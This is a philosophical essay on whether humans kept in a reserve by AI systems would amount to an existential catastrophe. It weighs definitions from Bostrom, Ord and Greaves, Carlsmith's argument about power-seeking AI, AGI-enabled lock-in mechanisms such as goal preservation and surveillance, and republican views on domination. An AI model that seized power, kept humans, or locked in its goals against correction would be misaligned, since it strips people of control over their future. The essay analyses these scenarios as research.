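Bostrom considered a case close to kept humanity as early as 2002, in a footnote to his section on crunches. He imagines a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this would be a crunch (he wrote "whimper", apparently by mistake), because unless the superintelligence were very limited, it would itself count as a form of posthumanity, and the case would be a shriek.

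Bostrom's later paper defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. AI systems that people built on Earth would qualify. If the AI systems that keep humans reach technological maturity, then humanity in Bostrom's sense has reached it, even if no human ever leaves the planet again. In that case, the keeping of humans is not permanent stagnation. It can be an existential catastrophe only if the future as a whole is badly flawed, and deciding whether it is requires a value judgement.

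On this view, humans kept in a reserve by AI systems barely affect whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe, because their lives are a tiny part of what the universe could hold. What the AI systems do with the rest of the universe matters far more. If the systems are not conscious, the outcome is one of Bostrom's examples of an unconsummated realization, a wealthy and capable future with almost no one to experience it. If they are conscious and flourishing, most of the potential value may still be realized. In that case, keeping a billion people in a reserve would not be an existential catastrophe, however little say those people had.

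Strangely, a humanity that governs itself and lives well on a permanent plateau has by definition suffered an existential catastrophe, while one that AI systems keep like pandas may not have, if the AI systems do well enough. Self-government has no independent weight in either verdict.

In one sentence of the paper, however, Bostrom writes that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biological nature may itself be an existential catastrophe. AI systems that decide what humans may change could permanently rule out such a transformation. But Bostrom says only that this may be a catastrophe, and it is hard to see why the loss would be drastic if Earth-originating intelligent life as a whole were thriving.

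Ord's definition can lead to a different verdict. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes his explanation that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we create new kinds of moral agents, he includes them in "humanity". An AI system that was very good at engineering but indifferent to moral argument would belong to humanity in Bostrom's sense but not in Ord's. The kept humans would then be all that was left of humanity, and almost all of their potential would be gone. If the AI systems do respond to moral reasons, the verdict under Ord's definition depends on what they achieve, as it does under Bostrom's.

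Convergence Analysis defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the potential of humanity and its descendants. It rejects a definition that might seem simpler, the destruction of the potential for value in the universe, whoever creates it, because aliens, or another intelligent species that evolved on Earth after us, might create value without humanity's help. It therefore accepts that an existential catastrophe might, at least in theory, not be bad at all.

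### Verdicts on the test outcomes

Of the five test outcomes, the human-run plateau counts as an existential catastrophe without further argument. Kept humanity counts if the AI systems waste what they control or, on Ord's view, if those systems are not moral agents.

The locked-in dictatorship also counts, as permanent stagnation if the regime blocks technological progress, or as flawed realization if it reaches technological maturity but still gives most people poor lives. Bostrom expects general agreement about a similar case, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. A slight chance of an overthrow doesn't exclude the dictatorship from Ord's definition, which allows for a remote chance of recovery.

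The successor world is not extinction in Bostrom's sense, because Earth-originating intelligent life continues. But the test outcome specifies only that the AI systems' lives are worth living, and Bostrom counts a future full of minds far less happy than they could have been as an unconsummated realization. A world of trillions of AI systems might therefore be an existential catastrophe if their lives were barely worth living, but might not be if their lives were excellent.

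If humans stay free but keep only a small share of the universe's resources, whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on how small the share is and what happens to the rest. Suppose they keep one galaxy of a hundred billion stars. On Bostrom's biological assumptions, they could have $10^{26}$ life-years, a hundred million times as many as in the kept-humanity scenario. They could also govern themselves and develop their technology as far as their resources allowed. But they would have only a hundred-millionth of the total, and if the AI systems created nothing of value with the rest, this would be an existential catastrophe even though humans were free. A share of a tenth or a third would be harder to classify, because neither Bostrom nor Ord gives a number for how much has to be lost.

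## The view that a large loss of expected value counts, and what makes a loss permanent

The threshold that Bostrom and Ord leave open is easier to set if we measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed this measure for a different reason. In their Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, and it is unclear whether this counts as one. Excluding it leaves out an event that we should try to prevent for the same reasons as extinction. But if we include it and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss wasn't permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees, and that a regime can reduce it drastically without removing all of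 it.

They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". The takeover in Example B meets this definition at once, whatever happens later. If the last chance of escape then disappears, humanity loses most of its remaining expected value, which they count as a second existential catastrophe.

In an online discussion of the paper, one participant objected that the definition depends entirely on what "value" means. Devout Christians, the participant argued, might regard proof that their religion was a hoax as an existential catastrophe, whereas whether humanity has gone extinct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant "value" to cover whatever we care about, and one of them replied that they had deliberately left it subjective. Bostrom's word "desirable" has the same problem, so the change to expected value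 doesn't make it worse.

### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves doubts that potential and expected value are different things. She considers three ways to make "potential" precise and finds that only one works.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything can reduce it, because hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in its place. This definition also gives the wrong answer in a case that Greaves calls *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, where a global regime has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so potential in this sense has not fallen.

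Counting only realistic possibilities would still rely on probabilities because, as Greaves points out, a realistic possibility is just one with a high enough probability. It then seems natural to weight every future by its probability instead of sorting futures into possible and impossible ones, so on this second reading, potential is expected value.

On the third reading, potential is the expected value the future would have if humanity followed the best course of action open to it. This has some appeal, since we say that a gifted student who never studies has potential. Greaves rejects it because many of the catastrophes people worry about involve humanity behaving badly. If everyone in a global dictatorship, including the dictator, acted as well as possible, the regime would end tomorrow, so on this reading the dictatorship has not destroyed any potential.

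On the third reading, by contrast, the loss would be permanent if AI systems kept humanity, because they would still decide what humans may change, however well the humans behaved. This reading therefore separates futures that people have ruined from futures that something else has taken from them. That difference may matter for deciding whom to blame, but a tyranny that lasts a billion years is hardly better because the people running it could in theory stop.

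Greaves concludes that a definition based on potential, once we understand the word properly, is equivalent to one based on expected value. She recommends the second because it causes less confusion.

### The formula and some numbers

Greaves compares each loss with the loss from immediate but painless extinction. An existential catastrophe is then an event that is close to as bad as extinction, or worse. The comparison also leaves out any value that doesn't depend on us, such as the pleasures of aliens whom we never meet. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

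$$E[V, p] - E[V, p_C] > \alpha \left( E[V, p] - E[V, p_X] \right)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the future and $p$ gives our present probabilities. $p_C$ gives the probabilities supposing that $C$ happens, and $p_X$ gives them supposing that humanity immediately and painlessly goes extinct. The left side is the loss from the event, and the bracket on the right is the loss from extinction. The event qualifies if its loss is more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for $\alpha$ but thinks 50% would also be reasonable, since the concept is vague.

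Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and will otherwise go extinct, which is worth 0:

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$$

Extinction would destroy all 50, so with $\alpha$ at 0.5 an event has to destroy more than 25. If AI systems take over and the result is kept humanity, worth 1, the loss is 49, or 98%. If a dictator takes over instead, life under the regime is also worth 1, and there is a 1% chance of returning to the future worth 100, the expected value is

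$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 100 = 1.99$$

The loss of expected value is 48.01, or about 96%. The chance of escape changes the loss by two percentage points, and no one has to decide whether the loss is permanent.

The regime would not be an existential catastrophe if it were likely enough to fall. With a chance $q$ of returning to 100, the expected value is $1 + 99q$, which reaches 25 when $q$ is about 24%. The chance of falling must exceed this 24% if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but only about 4% if $\alpha$ is 0.9.

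The values for the other test outcomes in this table are also assumptions. The AI systems in the small free share are assumed to create nothing of value, and life on the human-run plateau is assumed to be worth a little more than life in kept humanity because people on the plateau govern themselves.

| Outcome | Assumed expected value | Loss from 50 | Catastrophe if α = 0.5? | Catastrophe if α = 0.9? |
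|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept humanity | 1 | 98% | Yes | Yes |
| Locked-in dictatorship, 1% chance of escape | 1.99 | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Human-run plateau | 2 | 96% | Yes | Yes |
| Small free share, a tenth of resources | 10 | 80% | Yes | No |
| Small free share, a third of resources | 33 | 34% | No | No |
| Successor world, excellent AI lives | 80 | None | No | No |
| Successor world, AI lives barely worth living | 4 | 92% | Yes | Yes |

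The verdicts depend heavily on the values in the second column. Someone who thinks a comfortable billion people already have most of the value a future could contain might give kept humanity 60, and would then see it as an improvement on the gamble humanity faces now. Someone who thinks life under the dictatorship is worse than not existing might give the dictatorship −10. Its expected value would then be −8.9 even with the escape hatch, and the loss would be 118% of the loss from extinction.

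Any threshold also leaves out smaller losses. In *Strong World Government*, a case from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a powerful world government, but its authoritarian control makes the future 5% less valuable at all later times. A 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, yet it is worse in expectation than the 1% risk. MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people to pay attention to any event where decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%.

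### Whether the starting point should matter

Suppose instead that the good future had only a 1% chance to begin with, and that humanity would otherwise have gone extinct. The expected value was 1. If AI systems take over and the result is kept humanity, also worth 1, no expected value is lost, so there is no existential catastrophe. Yet the people live exactly as they did in the first example and have just as little say. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, kept humanity is an existential catastrophe only if the good future had more than a 2% chance.

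This dependence on prior expectations is a flaw if we want the definition to judge how a future turned out. Two forecasters could agree about every detail of life under the AI systems, and about how much that life is worth, but disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe because one thought humanity was almost certainly doomed anyway. Only the more optimistic forecaster would count this outcome in an estimate of existential risk.

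The dependence seems right for deciding what to do, though. Preventing the takeover in the doomed world would exchange a certain value of 1 for a 1% chance of 100, which is no better on average. Calling the takeover an existential catastrophe would wrongly imply that preventing it should take priority over almost everything else.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also see a problem with Bostrom's definition. It compares the future with the best that humanity could reach, so merely failing to achieve some enormous improvement counts as a catastrophe. They mention a planet where life might have arisen but never did. It would be strange to say that an existential catastrophe had been going on there for billions of years just because something good failed to happen.

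We should probably accept that the expected-value definition applies to events rather than final states. Whether kept humanity counts as an existential catastrophe then depends on what it replaced. The table above applies only to a world that starts at 50.

Because the measure is relative, it can also classify losses of very different sizes as existential catastrophes. Suppose life under the dictatorship is worth 0 instead of 1. The takeover lowers the expected value from 50 to 1, and closing the escape hatch lowers it from 1 to 0. Both are existential catastrophes, but the first loss is 49 times as large. Anyone using the term to set priorities would still need to compare the absolute losses.

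The definition also has difficulty with slow losses. Suppose that people hand over control of their institutions to AI systems in four steps, and that each step destroys 40% of the remaining expected value. If the value starts at 50, it falls to 30, 18, 10.8 and then about 6.5. No single step is an existential catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 0.5, but together they destroy 87% of the original expected value. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could follow this pattern. We could treat the whole sequence as one event. Greaves also discusses a version of the definition that compares the objective chances at two dates, which would count a slow loss without requiring us to identify the event that caused it.

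Most of the expected value may also come from an unlikely future. If there is a 1% chance of settling the galaxy, worth 10,000, and a 99% chance of a pleasant human-run plateau, worth 10, the expected value is 109.9. An event that rules out settling the galaxy removes 91% of that value, even though people will almost certainly live just as they would have lived anyway. A participant in the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord doubted that he would call such an event a catastrophe. The reply was that this is exactly the situation Bostrom has in mind, and that we normally want to include a future that stops further progress even if billions of people have good lives in it. Someone who isn't already inclined to agree with Bostrom may think the example counts against the definition.

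### Events that are as good as catastrophes are bad

Measuring catastrophes by changes in expected value suggests an opposite, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential *eucatastrophe*, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably one. Greaves suggests that the increase should be at least comparable to humanity's entire expected value before the event.

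The concept of a eucatastrophe, an event that greatly raises expected value, helps with cases where people might escape the dictatorship. If they overthrow it and get back to a future worth 100, the expected value rises from 1.99 to 100. We can then say that the takeover was an existential catastrophe and that a eucatastrophe later made up for it. Preventing the takeover was still worth almost any sacrifice, given what people knew at the time.

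The expected-value view can also count a takeover that leaves humans in a comfortable reserve as an existential eucatastrophe, a consequence few people would welcome. If the good future was worth 100 but had only one chance in a thousand, the expected value was 0.1, and a takeover that leaves humans in a reserve worth 1 multiplies it by ten. Conservationists might think in roughly this way about bringing the last few members of a species into captivity. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the captives have any control over their lives.

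Greaves adds that it is natural, though not compulsory, to use "event" in a fairly ordinary sense, in which founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event but never founding one is not. If technology on the human-run plateau gradually stops advancing, there may be no existential catastrophe at any point, whereas a regime that permanently banned further research could cause one, though people might live the same way in both cases.

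### Finding out about a catastrophe

We could avoid probabilities altogether by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Greaves thinks this definition is reasonable, but people living through a takeover could never be certain that it qualified. The definition might also count trivial acts as existential catastrophes, which would be a little strange. For example, helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later this could lead to a permanent tyranny.

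If we use expected value instead, we have to choose whose probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose objective ones, and one of them explained in the online discussion that this keeps the discovery of bad news from counting as a catastrophe. Astronomers who learn that a comet is heading for Earth will expect much less of the future than they did before, but the comet was already coming. Another participant noted that if the discovery were the catastrophe, we could protect the future by not studying existential risks.

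Objective probability is hard to define. The same author suggested imagining the probabilities that a well-informed outside observer, who doesn't know everything, would assign. Greaves considers the chances that appear in ordinary large-scale descriptions of the world, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even. But we can describe the world at many levels, such as biology, psychology and politics, and she finds working out which one matters unhelpfully complicated. She prefers evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility.

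This choice creates a problem, which she illustrates with *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. They organise a resistance and have good reason to hope that it will succeed within their lifetimes. Only the dictatorship's inner core knows that powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happens at the takeover. If the public later learns the truth, they are learning about a catastrophe that has already happened.

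The formula can give either result, depending on what it means to suppose that an event happens. If the evidence supports a 90% chance that the resistance will win, and freedom is worth 100 and the regime 1, the expected value is 90.1. *Conditioning* on the discovery means asking how likely each outcome is, given that people find compelling proof that the regime is permanent. Given such proof, permanence is almost certain, so the expected value drops to about 1 and the discovery would be an existential catastrophe.

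*Counterfactual imaging* means supposing that the discovery happens and changing only what it would cause. Finding proof that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the resistance would still win in the 90% of cases where it would have won anyway, and the proof in those cases would have to be misleading. The probabilities of permanence and escape do not change, so the expected value remains 90.1 and no expected value is lost. The distinction comes from decision theory, where philosophers use it to separate what an act causes from what it merely indicates.

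Greaves weakly prefers imaging for this reason. She notes that accepting the result of conditioning wouldn't waste any resources, because we probably couldn't make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news less likely.

Imaging gives the intuitive result for the takeover only if we describe the takeover fully. On the public's evidence, "a dictatorship takes over" leaves a 90% chance of escape, so it may not look like an existential catastrophe, but "a dictatorship takes over and nobody can ever remove it" does look like one. The people in kept humanity might similarly believe that the AI systems would step aside if asked. If the systems never would, then a takeover by systems that will never step aside is an existential catastrophe, even if no human ever learns that they won't.

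People born after the takeover would grow up knowing about it, so supposing that it happened would not change what they expect of the future. Relative to their evidence, it is therefore not an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that they could still truthfully say it *was* one, relative to the evidence people had before it happened.

### Enormous losses that do not last

A large loss of expected value can come from an event that ends quickly. In Greaves's *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people this century and tortures them for their entire lives. The victims outnumber the people expected to live after 2200. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would if humanity went extinct.

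Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic. The dangers people worry about would lower welfare across the whole future, and she includes "permanent" in her preferred definition to keep attention on them. The permanence condition is optional, and someone who wants one term for everything as bad as extinction has a good reason to drop it, because the victims' suffering is just as terrible even if it ends in 2200.

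In one sense, every loss is permanent, because no one can undo past harm such as the torture in Greaves's example. Greaves has in mind a stricter sense, in which a loss is permanent only if the future from each later date onwards is also worth much less than it would have been. The loss in her example doesn't meet this condition, because the future after 2200 is worth as much as it would have been without the torture.

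But if "permanent" meant that recovery never happens, we would again have to wait to find out whether the dictatorship in Example B was an existential catastrophe. We can avoid this by applying the condition to expected value. The takeover lowers the expected value of every later century, even though there is a 1% chance that the regime will fall.

### Whether a diminished humanity would stay diminished

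With the numbers used above and $\alpha$ at 0.5, kept humanity is an existential catastrophe only if its chance of full recovery is below about 24%. A very late recovery could still be worth nearly as much as an early one, since Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief on the scale of what a mature civilisation could achieve. Suppose that a kept population has a billion years to recover, with the same small chance of recovering each year. The total stays below 24% only if the yearly chance is below about one in 3.6 billion, which would require far more stability than any institution in history has had.

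Bostrom's doubts about permanent plateaus, which he develops in *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009), rest on this kind of reasoning. One case he considers is a civilisation that collapses and recovers forever. The cause of the collapses would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, too weak to kill everyone, and something no civilisation could ever learn to prevent. He thinks this would take a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism", something like a thermostat that keeps civilisation within a narrow range. He also finds it hard to think of a collapse that people would survive but never rebuild from.

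He considers it implausible that humanity will stay close to its present level, because that would mean we had reached the final human condition just when change was exceptionally fast. He calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had over the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100.

These trends are weak evidence about a plateau at a much higher level, where humans under advanced AI systems would probably be. They also come from a world where no one is deliberately preventing change. And a plateau may end in collapse or extinction, so a low chance of permanence does not imply a high chance of recovery.

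The history of dictatorship offers a little more evidence. In a draft chapter he quoted on Econlib in 2005, the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just luck.

Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime's survival depends on each new leader believing in the system as firmly as the last one did. A regime with freer neighbours must let its future leaders learn from those neighbours or it will fall dangerously behind, but what they learn tends to demoralise them. A world government would have no neighbours, so he regards any movement towards one as the great political danger. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which summarises his argument, lists technologies that could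 also help a regime last, including better surveillance, behavioural engineering to control citizens, and longer lives for leaders.

On Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He is open about how much guesswork this involves. A thousand years is a millionth of a billion years, so if humanity recovered afterwards, it would have lost almost none of its future. Even if his figure is right, it doesn't measure how likely a tyranny is to be an existential catastrophe in the expected-value sense.

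The case for much longer lock-in comes mostly from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. Such an institution would have to preserve its goal, stay motivated to pursue it, and defend itself.

Preserving the goal is the easiest part. A written constitution leaves later generations to argue about what its drafters meant. An institution with AGI could instead store entire minds that understood the goal in detail, and ask them about each new problem. It could correct errors by comparing backup copies, since the chance that random damage affects most of them falls exponentially with their number.

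Motivation is harder to preserve, because an AI system's goals might change as it learns. The institution could restart an unchanged version of the original system for each important decision and have it judge the case. It could also put the same question to many slightly different systems and follow the majority answer, which would cancel out random changes. If some line of thought tended to change the systems' values, the institution could forbid it. In the extreme case, it could halt all philosophy and technology.

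To defend itself, an institution that already dominated the world would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. It could manufacture enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone who might try. Volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight, so backup energy sources would protect against them. The report's main exceptions are an encounter with a more powerful alien civilisation and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

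*AGI and Lock-in* also reverses Bostrom's reasoning. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will probably enter one over a long enough period. This is compatible with Bostrom's view that unguarded plateaus eventually end, because his conclusion depends on the chance of leaving never getting too close to zero, while the paper's needs only one accessible state where it does. An AGI that compares its present goals with a stored original and corrects any difference might be the kind of mechanism Bostrom thought an endless cycle of collapse would need.

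Nobody has built such an institution, so the evidence is arguments about what engineers could do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but they are less sure about motivation because they can't show that they have excluded every possible source of drift. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they still think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But these are claims about feasibility, and the report has much less on how likely anyone is to try.

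In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this century could shape the very long-term future. He called his main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said he had no in-depth technical report to support it, only some informal notes by Riedel.

MacAskill and Assadi are more confident that lock-in will happen. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, they reply to what they call persistence scepticism, the view that the effects of any event short of the extinction of human-originating civilisation eventually fade. On this view, neither a dictatorship nor a period in an AI-run reserve would matter much in the long run. The view implies that even the effects of an AI takeover that killed every human would fade, because a civilisation of AI systems would still be human-originating.

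They think the sceptic underestimates how a temporary advantage can grow. A dictator who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to develop ways of holding it for twenty more. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, the dictator could then make the regime permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process, in which an institution starts out stable enough to last a few decades and repeatedly extends that period. If this is right, the fact that past tyrannies were short-lived is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of them had AGI.

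### What would let a kept population recover

Totalitarian states have typically fallen because of war, resistance and failed succession, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of these would do little to help humans kept by AI systems. An AI system with backup copies need not die or hand power to a successor. People can bring down a human government by refusing to work or by persuading soldiers not to shoot, but AI systems that do their own work and fighting don't depend on human cooperation. Humans could not catch up through new technology either, since the AI systems would decide what humans may develop.

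Comparison with outsiders might still matter if there were several groups of AI systems and some treated their humans better. A war between the groups could also give people a chance to change their situation, though it could just as easily kill them. If a single system controlled everything, people would have no outsiders to compare themselves with or appeal to.

The most likely way for humans to regain self-government is probably for the AI systems to change their minds. The systems might conclude after long moral reflection that humans ought to govern themselves, or their values might drift. But there is no reason to expect drift to favour humans, and a system that had kept them for sentimental or accidental reasons could stop caring whether they survived. Methods that prevent drift would also prevent the systems from changing their minds through reflection, because a system that restores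 its original values after every deviation will also undo improvements.

People could improve their chances of later leaving the arrangement if they still had some influence when it began. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests making institutions stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. AI systems that protected humans under these terms would have to accept a vote to end the protection. If people could actually hold such a vote, they would always have a way out, and humanity would hardly be "kept" any more. A misaligned AI that had taken control against everyone's wishes would have no obvious reason to allow such a vote.

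Even a successful escape might come too late to recover much value. While humans lived in their reserve, AI systems would be settling the rest of the accessible universe. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi suspect, the AI systems could keep what they had taken, and the freed humans might be left with only the Solar System. Humans would govern themselves again, but if the AI systems created nothing of value, the expected value of the future would hardly rise.

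## The view that losing control of the future counts

Many of us would celebrate if people escaped from an AI-run reserve, even if their escape added very little expected value, because they could again decide how to live. On some views, the loss of this ability is what makes something an existential catastrophe. On these views, keeping humanity in such a reserve counts as a catastrophe however well people live there, because they can no longer decide or correct their course.

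Losing control of the future could count as an existential catastrophe for two reasons. Control may matter as a means, because a future that humans don't steer will probably turn out badly. It may also matter in itself, so that losing it is a terrible loss even if everything else goes well. These reasons lead to different conclusions if AI systems take over and then create exactly the future that humans would have chosen after ten thousand years of careful thought. Someone who values control only as a means can object to the risk but not to the result, while someone who values it in itself will say that humanity has still lost something enormous.

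### Keeping the ability to change course

Bostrom argues that because we are uncertain about what is valuable, there is "great option value" in being able to find out and steer accordingly. This argument supports control as a means, because control lets us learn more before deciding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two ideals of the future and each has a 50% chance of being the right one. A future built on the right ideal is worth 100, and one built on the wrong ideal is worth nothing. If humanity commits itself now, the expected value is 50. If it waits and has a 90% chance of working out which ideal is right, the expected value is 90, so the ability to wait and choose is worth

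$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 100 = 40$$

AI systems that permanently imposed one of these ideals would destroy this 40. Misaligned systems might well pursue neither ideal, which would make the loss larger.

The benefit depends on the 90%. Bostrom says that to have good chances, a civilisation would need much more knowledge and better judgement than we have, so that it could predict what each option would lead to and understand what that would mean. It would also need more technology, more resources and better global coordination, which would give it more options, and its values must not become corrupted along the way. Kept humans could study philosophy for a million years and perhaps develop good judgement, but they would have few resources to act on their conclusions, and the AI systems wouldn't have to listen.

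This argument doesn't require humans to hold the option of steering the future. Bostrom's "humanity" can include AI systems, so they could hold it instead. If they were open-minded and had a 99% chance of finding the right ideal, a takeover would raise the expected value from 90 to 99. The argument therefore counts against kept humanity only if the AI systems are likely to be worse than humans at finding out what is valuable, or less inclined to pursue it. That seems a reasonable prediction about systems with fixed goals that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that being ruled by AI systems is bad in itself.

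### Disempowerment and catastrophe as separate steps

Carlsmith (2021) gives this prediction its own probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He sets out a six-premise argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
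|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
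| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| "This disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He calls his numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the individual premises.

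The last premise makes little difference to his total, which would be 5.4% without it. But a reader who accepts his other figures and gives the AI systems an even chance of creating a good future would arrive at 2.7%. For someone who counts the loss of control itself as the catastrophe, the last premise is true by definition.

Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought about this premise very much. He roughly follows Ord and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it drastically reduces the value of the paths that civilisation could realistically take. The premise could therefore be false if the AI systems created something good. Carlsmith thinks it is a bad reason for optimism to expect all sufficiently intelligent minds to come to want what is right. An AI system built to lose at chess would not realise that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty, as it became more intelligent. He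 finds it harder to assess whether intelligent agents might adopt cooperative goals for strategic reasons, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on this if the AI systems were much more powerful than us. The systems might also be happy, or partly aligned with human values.

Carlsmith worries that we could lose control before we are mature enough to understand the possible futures and choose wisely between them, including futures in which we share power with AI. His argument is close to Bostrom's but puts more emphasis on humans making the choice. He does not claim that humans have "some deep right to power over AI systems".

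Two later papers, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), also separate the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity from the claim that this would be an existential catastrophe. The premises in the 2026 paper, unlike Carlsmith's, do not each assume the ones before. Separating the two claims lets a reader accept every prediction about AI systems taking power and still deny that the result would be an existential catastrophe.

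### Carrying on a shared project

Robert Adams's idea that we owe loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project suggests why control might matter in itself. In the passage Bostrom quotes, Adams compares human history to a person's life. People care about the shape of their whole lives and how it connects with their past, not only about how good each experience is. Adams thinks the shape of human history similarly matters beyond how well people live at any given time.

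Suppose a woman has spent twenty years building up a school when a rich stranger confines her to a beautiful house and gives her everything she asks for. Her days may be as pleasant as before, but she can no longer do what she was trying to do with her life. A humanity that was cared for but had no control over its future could suffer a similar loss on a much larger scale, even if no one was unhappy.

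It is less clear how much control the project requires. Humans kept by AI systems could carry on with most of it, though they could act on their ideas about justice only when the systems allowed it. But nobody has ever controlled the whole course of human history. Adams's view seems to require that people remain free to continue their projects, which is less than collective control over the future.

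Adams adds that even beings from another planet would owe the project respect if they had some understanding of it. If so, AI systems that understood it would owe it respect too. They might show this respect while keeping most of the universe for themselves, provided they stopped deciding what humans may change.

### Why a kind master may still be a master

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) denies that this would be lucky, however well the computers treated us. He relies on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy according to which people are free only if nobody dominates them.

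Sparrow takes his definition of domination from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. A master can therefore dominate people without interfering. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

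Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might avoid dominating us. If it interfered only for our own good, it would be a benevolent dictator. It could also ask us what we wanted and explain its decisions, but this would be enough only if we could stop it when its explanations didn't convince us. Citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, and Sparrow doubts that humans could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if an AI were certain never to want to harm us, it would still have the power to do so, and we would depend on its wishes.

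He concludes that we would remain free only if the AI *could not* act against our interests. He doubts we could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and thinks a machine with such restricted desires might not be a genuine agent. A machine with a fixed idea of our interests might also keep serving that idea after we had changed our minds about what our interests are. If superintelligence is a real prospect, he thinks, our concern for freedom gives us a strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

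Luck replies that the same argument applies to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in our choices, and we could not remove such a God from power. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that there is no God, even a perfectly good one. Luck expects many people to reject this conclusion, and he thinks they should give up the assumption that we ought to want complete freedom.

Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, humans become decadent with the help of technology from a friendly superintelligence, and then decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can, and it stops the attack. He finds the second future better even though the AI dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom,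 which is as much freedom as possible under an agent that interferes only when interfering is right. Parents' power over their children is a familiar example of acceptable domination.

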